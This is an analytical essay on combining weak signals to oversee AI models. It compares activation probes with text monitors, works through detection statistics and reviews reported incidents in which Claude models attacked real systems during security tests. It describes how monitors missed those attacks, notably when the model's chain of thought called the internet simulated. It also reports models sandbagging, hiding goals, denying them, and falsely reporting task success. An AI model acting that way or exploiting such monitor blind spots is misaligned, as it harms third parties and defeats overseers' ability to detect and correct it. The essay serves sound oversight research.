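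Irrelevant details can also make a judgment more extreme. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that such details change how well a person fits a stereotype. Details that suit the stereotype of a lazy student could make people more confident that the student's grades are bad. This would be harder to correct than a steady pull towards the average, because nobody could predict which way a given detail would shift the judgment.

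We would expect dilution if people average evidence when they should add it. If one piece of evidence puts the probability at 90 percent and an irrelevant detail puts it at 50, averaging them gives 70. Adding their log-odds keeps the probability at 90 percent, because the irrelevant detail contributes zero points. A formula that adds preset points therefore can't suffer from dilution, as long as the points are correct.

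### Formulas against judgement

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed a large body of evidence that formulas combine information better than people do. It also found that, surprisingly, a formula's weights hardly need to be right. In one study, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave them. A formula that fitted its weights to past students' test scores, grades and colleges reached 0.38 on new students. Putting the three measures on a common scale and adding them up reached 0.48.

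Even random weights did about as well as formulas that imitated the judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. Dawes notes that fitted weights become reliable only with about 15 or 20 past cases for each measure in the formula. Rough preset weights may therefore work as well as any others for an overseer of AI models.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they see. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and rated how severe each case was. The ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors recorded did.

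*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average than experts' own predictions, and substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. The usual argument for using a formula is therefore that it does at least roughly as well as a person and sometimes much better.

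This research supports giving weak signals a preset vote rather than discussing them in a meeting, where a group might weigh an audit against testers' doubts with no fixed rule. It doesn't support giving every signal an equal vote. Dawes's formulas used measures that experts had chosen because they were informative, and Dawes mostly compared the results with those of human judges. It can also be unclear whether a signal's weight should be positive, since the best weight on a worse signal is sometimes negative, as in the airline section.

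Dawes also judged the formulas by correlation, reasoning that most social choices involve picking the best of several candidates. A ranking is enough to choose students, but an overseer is usually deciding about a single model and needs a probability.

### People and AI in 2026

The lie classifier was a simple program, and its human partners were guessing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues published a broader test, with questions on science, factual knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 people answered the same questions without seeing its answers.

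On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority human answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues combined the two with rules that used the AI's answer but switched to the human one when the AI's confidence was low. The best rules reached 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. They estimate that their study had only a 5.4 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, so the true gain could easily be zero.

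The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so choosing between their answers could have raised the AI's accuracy to at most about 78 percent. If their errors had been unrelated, the share of such questions would have been about 15.5 percent. People were right on roughly 60 percent of the questions the AI answered correctly but only 29 percent of those it got wrong, because many of the same questions were hard for both.

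The rules couldn't capture most of those 8.9 points because they couldn't identify the questions involved. On the three sets of deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and the simple combination gained nothing on any of them. However, people recognised the patterns of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine operations. An overseer might therefore want both judgments, but the AI's confidence didn't indicate when to rely on the people.

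Showing people the AI's suggested answers helped less than the overall gain in accuracy suggests. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people who saw its two most likely answers were right 38.3 percent of the time, up from 28.4 percent without help. Accuracy rose 17.4 points where the AI was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People had mostly learned to agree with the AI. The judges in the lie experiment made the opposite mistake by ignoring a machine that was more accurate than they were.

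The results might be better with experts, since these participants were also members of the public. The gap in ability matters too. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, people were right 80.6 percent of the time, and combining them reached 89.3 percent. That gain of 1.6 points is four times as large, and the people were much closer to the AI's level. When people are further behind, Xu and colleagues suggest looking for a better guide than the AI's stated confidence, such as probes that read its internal activations to detect when it is confidently wrong.

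## Activation probes beside monitors that read text

Developers usually monitor an AI agent with a second language model, which reviews the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls this typical practice and warns that several properties that make it work are weakening. The monitor and the agent are also trained on much the same text, so they may share blind spots. A probe, a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activations, might fail on different cases.

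### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers at each of its layers. These numbers are its activations. To train a probe, researchers run the model on examples whose labels they know, such as honest and deceptive answers, and record the activations. They then fit a formula that separates the two groups. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives a text of n tokens the score

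(w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n + b,

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The probe flags the text if the score is above a threshold. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe of this kind on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They fed the model the opening words of simple facts, such as "The blue whale is the", as if they were its own reply. The same words followed either an instruction to pretend to be honest or an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, so the probe could learn only from the difference the instruction made inside the model.

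Activations can differ even when the visible text doesn't. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it. Without the written reasoning, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure. A probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

Still, a probe has no separate source of facts. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that the input and the model's weights fully determine the activations. Someone with the full input, a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could learn nothing more from a probe. In practice, a text monitor has neither the weights nor the time to repeat the model's computation, while a probe reads results the model has already computed.

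Text monitors and activation probes may fail on different cases. A text monitor can check claims against what it knows and follow a long series of events, but a persuasive explanation may mislead it. A probe doesn't weigh explanations, but it may react to anything that produces activations like those in its training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers were more independent than those of pairs of text classifiers, but they could still be strongly correlated.

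### Two ways to score a detector

Papers on probes mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the same measure as the AUC in the lie-detection experiments. It measures only how well a detector ranks bad cases above harmless ones. An overseer has to choose a threshold, so the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate is more useful. To measure it, researchers set the threshold so that, say, 1 percent of harmless cases exceed it, then count the share of bad cases that do.

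The two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders. Suppose one detector scores 8 percent of harmless cases above every bad case and the other 92 percent below every bad case. Its AUROC is 0.92, but it catches no bad cases at any false positive rate below 8 percent. Suppose a second detector gives its top scores to 30 percent of the bad cases and scores everything else at random. Its AUROC is only 0.65, but it catches about 31 percent of bad cases at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

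Low false positive rates matter because harmless cases are so common. Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 95 percent of harmful exchanges and 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

### A strong result that didn't travel well

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe in situations quite unlike its training data, in which Llama concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. When its threshold was set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive replies. They still judged this insufficient for a robust defence against deception. The chat was unrelated to deception, so the 1 percent doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an honest reply about, say, share trading.

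The detection rate was also sensitive to how the threshold was set. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, while the original paper described using the average score of each reply. Correcting this lowered detection on a role-playing test from 96 to 73.2 percent. Such a mistake doesn't show up in the AUROC, which doesn't use the threshold.

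Narrow training causes further problems. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* that probes like this one often flag fiction and role-play, perhaps because they detect a broader difference between recalling facts and inventing things. On Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, the standard probe had an AUROC of only 0.374 on a test in which the model knew the facts but was under pressure to lie. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank honest answers as more suspicious than lies. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.626 on this test, but would lower it from 0.984 to 0.016 on another. An overseer therefore can't safely give a signal a negative weight without knowing which kind of case it is dealing with.

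Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and traced 71 percent of the variation in performance to the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions. The choice of layer and the choice of facts each explained less than 3 percent. They then trained probes with instructions written for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and dishonesty under pressure. Picking the best of these probes for each of ten tests raised the AUROC by 0.108 on average, but that choice relied on the test results. A later version of the paper, *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*, reports a gain of 0.032 from a single probe used on all the tests. An overseer who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect should count on a gain closer to 0.032.

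Running all the specialised probes at once adds less than running the same number of independent ones would. Six of them, including the probes for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had scores that correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. By the formula in the airline section, six sources with an error correlation of 0.84 count as less than 1.2 independent ones. That estimate may be slightly too low, because the 0.84 is a correlation between scores, which also agree when the probes are right.

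### Cheap probe first, language model second

A probe can be useful even when it is less accurate than a language model, because it is much cheaper to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect when requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ask for help with cyberattacks. Checking every request with a language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. The best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models they were compared with, and Google has since put similar probes into its public Gemini products.

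Kramár and colleagues combine three kinds of error into a single weighted error rate. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic raises the weighted rate as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a weighted rate of about 8.8 percent. The first two columns below are plain averages over the test sets of each type.

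| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary traffic | Attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 11.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 19.0% | 2.21% |
| Chosen probe | 1.0% | 16.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5% | 29.3% | 3.71% |
| Simple linear probe | 0.8% | 58.8% | 6.18% |

The simple linear probe did especially badly on very long prompts. The chosen probe scores text by its most suspicious short stretch instead of averaging over all of it, which brought its error close to that of the better language models. It missed fewer of the attacks in very long prompts than Flash did (3 percent compared with 6 percent), but more of those spread over several turns of conversation (26 percent compared with 14 percent).

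Kramár and colleagues then combined the cheap probe with the more expensive language model in a cascade. The system allows prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and passes the rest to the language model. Passing 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade with about a fiftieth of Flash's running cost had a lower error than Flash, which implies that it passed on only about 2 percent of prompts.

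A cascade can make fewer mistakes than either of its parts if each part handles the prompts it classifies better. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the probe alone would make 26 mistakes and the language model alone would make 20. The cascade sends the language model only the 80 prompts on which the probe is least confident. If the probe would get 16 of those 80 wrong and the language model gets 6 wrong, the cascade makes 16 mistakes in total, 10 by the probe on the prompts it keeps and 6 by the language model. The language model would have made its other 14 mistakes on prompts it never receives. This also explains why passing on more prompts eventually made the results worse.

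The cost saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Most of the confidence intervals overlapped, and Kramár and colleagues drew their cost curves by trying thresholds on the test data. Probes paired with Flash also beat probes paired with Pro, the more expensive model, at every level of cost.

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which adds about 1 percent to the computing required. The United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the probe passes on about 5.5 percent of exchanges and then gets a vote in the final score, where it has a weight of 55 percent and the classifier has 45 percent.

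*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the combined score as an average of logits, which are log-odds. Averaging log-odds instead of adding them normally understates independent evidence. Here it doesn't change which chats are flagged, because halving every score preserves their ranking and the developers set the threshold afterwards to produce a fixed refusal rate on harmless chats.

The cases where a probe is least confident aren't always the best ones to pass to a more expensive model, which may be just as uncertain about them. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) trains a second probe to estimate how much the expensive model would improve on the first probe's answer, then passes on the cases with the largest estimated improvement.

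### Which signal is the weak one?

Monitors that read text can outperform probes that look inside the model. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI led for most of the month and wrote afterwards that text monitors had performed much better than expected. Its text-only method reached an average AUROC of 0.926, using a judge model with 9 billion parameters that answered each question itself before checking the tested model's reply. Adding internal signals raised the average to 0.945. Among the organisers' own baselines, a plain text judge averaged 0.758 and three probes averaged between 0.565 and 0.644.

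EleutherAI later tested five linear probes, and each ranked lies below honest answers on at least one dataset. Its final entry used a single probe, and only when the suspect had used tools and the judge found no factual claim to check. It used a second internal signal in every case, which was how strongly the suspect favored "yes" over "no" when asked whether its reply had been honest. The gain from 0.926 to 0.945 therefore doesn't show how much the probe added.

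The competition may have favoured text judges, because most of its lies were about facts that a judge could check. EleutherAI also built 120 conversations in which a model gave the same reply, that it didn't know the answer, although in half of them it did. Three judges told the two groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to infer what the suspect knew. Similar training makes language models share mistakes, but here it helped the judges. It would stop helping if the suspect knew something that the judge didn't.

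Cooney and colleagues compared the 2025 probe with two other monitors. One is a newer probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers whether it lied. The other is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and answer. They scored each monitor by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing at random would score about 0.5. When prompts told open models to lie, both probes typically scored above 0.8. On models that the researchers had trained to hide a behaviour, the older probe scored 0.52, the newer one 0.65 and the judge 0.82. Part of the judge's lead came from the choice of cases, because the researchers kept only those where the model's reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

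The older probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on these trained liars, so its scores contained some information. Applying a threshold set on ordinary chat discarded almost all of it.

On Llama 3.3 70B, the model from the 2025 study, the older probe did better instead, scoring 0.84 to the judge's 0.53. Llama doesn't normally write out its reasoning before it answers, so the judge probably had too little to read. That probe also outscored the judge on three older Gemma models, but the judge scored higher on all the other models.

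Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, tried much richer probes in October 2026. The probes were trained on up to 152,980 transcripts and read six layers, in some designs across many tokens. The researchers tested them on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their normal work. In one set of tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. These scores are close, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agent's steps after the hidden task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did.

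The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning out because they expect written reasoning to become less reliable. They also set the thresholds on the test data, so the false positive rate could be higher in real use. Most of the training data is artificial. In November, FAR.AI released *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic set of more realistic agent scenarios, for further tests.

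The measures in this table differ from row to row, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Test | Text monitor | Probe | Weaker signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues: cyberattack requests, weighted error | 2.04% | 2.64% | Probe, slightly |
| EleutherAI: competition baselines, AUROC | 0.758 | 0.565 to 0.644 | Probe |
| Cooney and colleagues: trained liars, balanced accuracy | 0.82 | 0.52 to 0.65 | Probe |
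| Cooney and colleagues: Llama told to lie, balanced accuracy | 0.53 | 0.74 to 0.84 | Text monitor |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues: hidden tasks, AUROC | 0.977 | 0.987 | Text monitor |

Even one probe on one model can be strong or useless depending on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so. It behaved normally with free users. At a false positive rate of 2 percent, their probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to enterprise customers, a likelihood ratio of 47. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe flagged 2 percent of the denials, a ratio of 1. The researchers suggest the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. If an audit tested only the free version, a clean probe result would be no evidence that the model lacked the goal.

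A simpler internal signal can also make the probe redundant. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908. Asking each model whether it had been truthful, then comparing the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no", gave 0.913.

### What a second signal adds at the same false positive rate

Either the probe or the text monitor can be the weak signal, so an overseer needs a test that doesn't assume which one it is. Gao measured how much a probe adds to a text-based classifier when the threshold allows a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. In a test of recognising high-stakes requests, adding activations raised detection from 38 to 64 percent, although the AUROC rose only from 0.94 to 0.96. When the limit was 10 percent, the gain shrank to about 8 points, and its 95 percent interval included zero. The text classifier looked only at words, and the probe would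 probably have added less to a language model.

Another of Gao's tests was to predict whether an agent would follow malicious instructions planted in its data. At the 5 percent setting, the text classifier caught 2 of 38 bad cases, and the combination with activations caught 1. A different probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38. Choosing by AUROC can also mean rejecting the better detector. In a third test, Gao trained a probe specifically for low false positive rates, which lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10 percent setting from 78 to 81 percent.

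Text checks that take little compute can also pass this kind of test. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success on tasks they have failed. When each method could flag 5 percent of transcripts, a small classifier based on word frequencies caught 51 percent of the false reports, and the best language-model judge caught 6 percent. Their scores had a correlation of 0.41, and each caught some cases that the other missed, so even the judge might add useful information. At a flag rate of 10 percent, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so it is suitable for triggering review but not for vetoing a decision.

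Adding another alarm can never lower detection if the false positive rate is not held fixed. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the best single detector caught 46 of 49 cases. Two detectors caught 48 when either could raise the alarm, and a third added nothing. Each detector's threshold stayed the same, so the combined false alarm rate could only rise, and the paper treats its detection figures as an upper bound.

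A fair test of adding a second signal holds the total false positive rate fixed. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 percent of bad cases at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and 74 percent at a rate of 0.5 percent. An overseer who can tolerate 1 percent could start from the stricter setting and use the remaining 0.5 percent either to loosen the monitor, which catches another 6 percent of all bad cases, or to add a probe as a separate alarm. The probe is better only if it catches more than about 23 percent of the bad cases that the stricter monitor misses (6 of 26 percentage points) while adding no more than half a percentage point of false positives.

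A probe that catches only 25 percent of all bad cases therefore passes if its misses are unrelated to the monitor's, while one that catches 60 percent fails if the monitor already catches nearly all of the same cases. Combining the two scores with preset weights, as Anthropic does, may work better than using separate alarms. The overseer should still compare detection at the same total false positive rate.

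That comparison takes data. Gao gives the smallest number of independent harmless cases needed to set a threshold that, with 95 percent confidence, keeps false alarms below a rate α:

log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

This comes to 59 cases for a rate of 5 percent and 299 for 1 percent. The cases also have to resemble those in actual use. In the test with planted instructions, the main monitors' thresholds were meant to give 10 percent false alarms but gave 19 to 20 percent on new cases. False alarms add up over repeated checks, as they do over several vetoes. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are unrelated, ten checks of one harmless task have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one.

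Bad cases are scarcer, as with planted faults. A monitor that catches 74 of 100 bad cases leaves only 26 to test the probe on. If the probe caught 6 of those, the 95 percent interval for its catch rate would run from about 11 to 42 percent, which is too wide to show whether adding the probe was better than loosening the monitor.

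## The Claude Mythos 5 incident: what simpler checks saw

Two monitors usually make different mistakes because they run on different models or read different inputs. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that one monitor gave very different results on the same transcript depending on whether it could read the model's chain of thought.

The transcript came from a security failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during security tests. The models were given hacking exercises against fictional targets and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth, involving Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The company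 was most worried about Mythos 5, which kept describing the internet as a simulation in its reasoning despite considerable evidence that it was real. A late training choice probably made this tendency worse.

### One monitor with and without the reasoning

Anthropic's offline monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter, reviews transcripts after the event. It looks mainly for catastrophic sabotage but also for unusually reckless actions. When it read the Mythos 5 transcript with the chain of thought, it flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the user's turns, the tool calls (the model's commands to other software) and the results, the same monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

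The reasoning led the monitor to repeat the model's mistake of treating the setting as simulated and the activity as therefore permitted. Removing the text that contained this mistake made the monitor's errors more independent of the model's, although it also left the monitor with less information.

Another experiment gave a similar result without any monitor. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be probably real. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real for only 1 percent of actions, described the results as part of the simulation for 72 percent, and ignored the question for 27 percent. The copies had the same training as the original, so training can't explain the difference. Unlike the original,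 they hadn't read hours of text written on the assumption that nothing was real. Ghanem's advice that human reviewers should record a judgement before seeing the machine's is likewise meant to keep earlier conclusions from influencing theirs.

The 79 percent would be more convincing if Anthropic had also reported how often the copies called simulated results real. If they did so half the time, a verdict of "real" would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

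A perfect reasoner could only gain from reading the chain of thought, because it would give the claim "this is a simulation" its proper weight, which is probably small. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulated environment, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. In all of those runs, its reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. A statement that appears in every harmful run is at least as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones, so it can't be evidence that a run is harmless. However, the recreated environment really was a simulation, so the claim may be less common when a model does harm in the real world.

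The UK's AI Security Institute found similar reasoning after a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during the institute's own security tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a software project that contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants. The model often inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI agent, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so the file is no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, and all of them pointed towards a simulation. Because these errors all run in the same direction, they don't cancel out, and a monitor gains nothing from reading more of them.

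### Is 50 percent better than 1 percent?

A monitor's flag rate on a bad transcript is hard to interpret without its flag rate on harmless ones. Models are supposed to break into things in security exercises, so a monitor that sees only the actions may flag a large part of a proper exercise. Suppose it flags 25 percent of actions in ordinary exercises without the chain of thought and 0.1 percent with it. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 without the chain of thought (50 divided by 25) and 10 with it (1 divided by 0.1). Each flag would be stronger evidence when the monitor sees the chain of thought, even though that view looked useless. Anthropic doesn't publish the rates on harmless exercises.

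The Mythos 5 run contained nearly 1,900 actions, so a flag rate of 1 percent would mean about 19 flags. If harmless runs of that length typically produced two, 19 would be alarming. Whether the monitor missed the incident therefore depends partly on the rule for turning flags into an alert. An overseer can change that rule without changing the monitor.

### Where the reasoning was the only clue

Anthropic tried several monitors on the three incidents. The figures below are shares of actions, or of turns for the cybersecurity classifiers.

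| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with chain of thought | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Incident caught, no rate given |
| Offline monitor, without it | About 50% | Not given | Nothing flagged |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |

The offline monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. The model had lost access to its assigned target and attacked neighbouring systems, which it took for other participants' targets. Near the end, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. The monitor flagged none of the user's turns, tool calls or results. Anthropic suggests that the harm was hard to detect from those alone.

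The auto-mode classifier also did badly on this incident. Anthropic says this was because the run looked unusually like a regular exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block. The two failures probably have the same cause. The actions were wrong because of who owned the machines, and the commands didn't reveal that. A third monitor that read only actions would probably have failed as well.

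If denials were independent, auto mode would deny any given three consecutive actions, and so bring in the user, 29 percent of the time at the Mythos 5 rate but only about once in 2,900 times at the internal model's rate. These figures are rough, because real denials come in clusters and a model changes its behaviour after a block. Still, a rule of this kind turns a moderate difference in flag rates into a much larger difference in how soon a person finds out.

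The cybersecurity classifiers gave the most consistent results in the table, but they are the least useful for telling whether an exercise has gone wrong. On the full transcripts, they fired within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Even when they scored only the actions, they flagged many turns before each model had reached the internet. A signal that fires on almost every hacking exercise has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for whether a particular one has gone wrong.

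Neither view of the transcript can replace the other. The full view missed Mythos 5 and the stripped view missed the internal model, so an alert that required both views to agree would have missed two of the three incidents. Alerting when either view flagged a transcript would have caught all three, but it would also have raised both views' false alarms.

A model's reasoning won't always contain the missing clue either. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations of the British incident, models that went ahead with an attack mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the model. A monitor that relied on such mentions would miss the remaining 43 to 89 percent of attacks. The internal model's remark may also have been lucky. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where the model recognised the company, the model backed off within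 ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays.

An overseer could also treat a large gap between the two views as a reason to investigate. If the actions look dangerous but the reasoning makes them look acceptable, somebody should check whether the excuse is true. The gap can only justify a check, because it would often appear in proper exercises too, where the excuse is true. But the check is sometimes very easy. For example, an overseer can inspect the network to find out whether a test is connected to the internet, without asking the model.

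### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for incidents also depended on a crude check. Its first review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and time was short, it used an AI agent to do the search. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident among them, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

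The agent couldn't find an incident in transcripts that the search had left out, however well it judged the ones it read. The clerical job of assembling a complete set for an outsider exposed the gap. Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. The crude scan described earlier passed 9.2 million of them to a Claude model, which found the four known incidents (seven runs) and no others as serious.

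| | Transcripts | Known incident runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Flagged by the crude scan | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |

The scan flagged all seven runs and 1.9 percent of all other runs, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 52, or 17 decibans. That is stronger evidence than the clean audit in the first worked example, which provided 13 decibans. A flag alone is a poor reason to stop a run only because incidents are so rare. Stopping every flagged run would stop 1.3 million harmless runs for each real incident, which makes sense only if a miss is more than 1.3 million times as bad as a false alarm.

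The same flag is excellent as a trigger. Suppose a model's review of one transcript costs 10 cents. Reviewing all 481 million would cost about $48 million, or $12 million for each of the four incidents. Reviewing only the flagged ones would cost $920,000, or $230,000 per incident. A random sample of 9.2 million would have cost the same but would have had only about a 13 percent chance of including any of the seven runs. Sampling was the earlier practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews of evaluations only after the fact, on a sample of transcripts.

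The second stage has a harder job than the first. The reviewing model would have to supply a further likelihood ratio of 1.3 million to give a flagged transcript even odds of being a real case. If it wrongly escalated one in a thousand of the harmless transcripts flagged, people would receive about 9,200 false alarms along with the seven real cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts reached a person.

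### How much a clean search proves

Finding four incidents out of four is only weak evidence that the search detects most such incidents. A search that detected only half of them would still find all four one time in 16, and the 95 percent interval for the detection rate runs from about 40 to 100 percent. Anthropic also knew about all four before it ran the wider search, so finding them again wasn't a blind test.

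A pattern search matches web addresses whether or not they are described as simulated, so the first stage doesn't share the offline monitor's weakness. The second stage might, because it relied on a Claude model to read the transcripts. If that model saw the chain of thought, it could have accepted the same excuse in another transcript and not flagged it. It did recognise the Mythos 5 incident, which is reassuring. But a trigger that works differently from the main evidence loses much of its value if the follow-up check has the same weakness as the offline monitor.

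Human follow-up can also fail. In separate work, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may well come to expect them. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

The rate of one run in 69 million is also a bad starting probability for most purposes, because most of those transcripts offered no opportunity for such an incident. When the AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with a deliberately open internet connection, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 11 to 35 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).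 An overseer who wants to give another model an open connection during a hacking exercise should start much closer to 21 percent than to one in 69 million.

Whether a sign of internet access should be a trigger or a veto also depends on the setting. The 481 million mixed transcripts include many harmless ones that contain public addresses. A test that is supposed to be offline should never connect to the outside, so false alarms should be rare, and ending a test run does little harm. Anthropic has since built a classifier for such tests that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, though it built them with the incidents in mind.

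### Which evidence the investigators trusted

Anthropic's investigators used four methods to investigate why the models had behaved this way. They read the chain of thought and interrupted the transcript at various points to ask the model questions. They also used resampling, which means editing what the model has seen, rerunning it from that point and checking whether its actions change. Finally, they used interpretability tools on the model's activations.

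They trusted the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. They were less certain about resampling and interpretability, which are sensitive to technical details and produce results that can be interpreted in more ways.

That ranking is odd given what happened in July, when the company called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models regularly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone. The chain of thought and the answers are both self-reports. A model that reasons from a false premise will often repeat it when asked, so agreement between the two adds little evidence.

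The answers were also unstable. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm 13 percent of the time in one set of questions and 27 percent when the question was presented as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7 percent.

Resampling from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan showed that what it said about its surroundings was almost useless for predicting what it would do. Adding evidence at that point that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said so from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went outside its test environment stayed at about 45 percent. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then, in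 22 percent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

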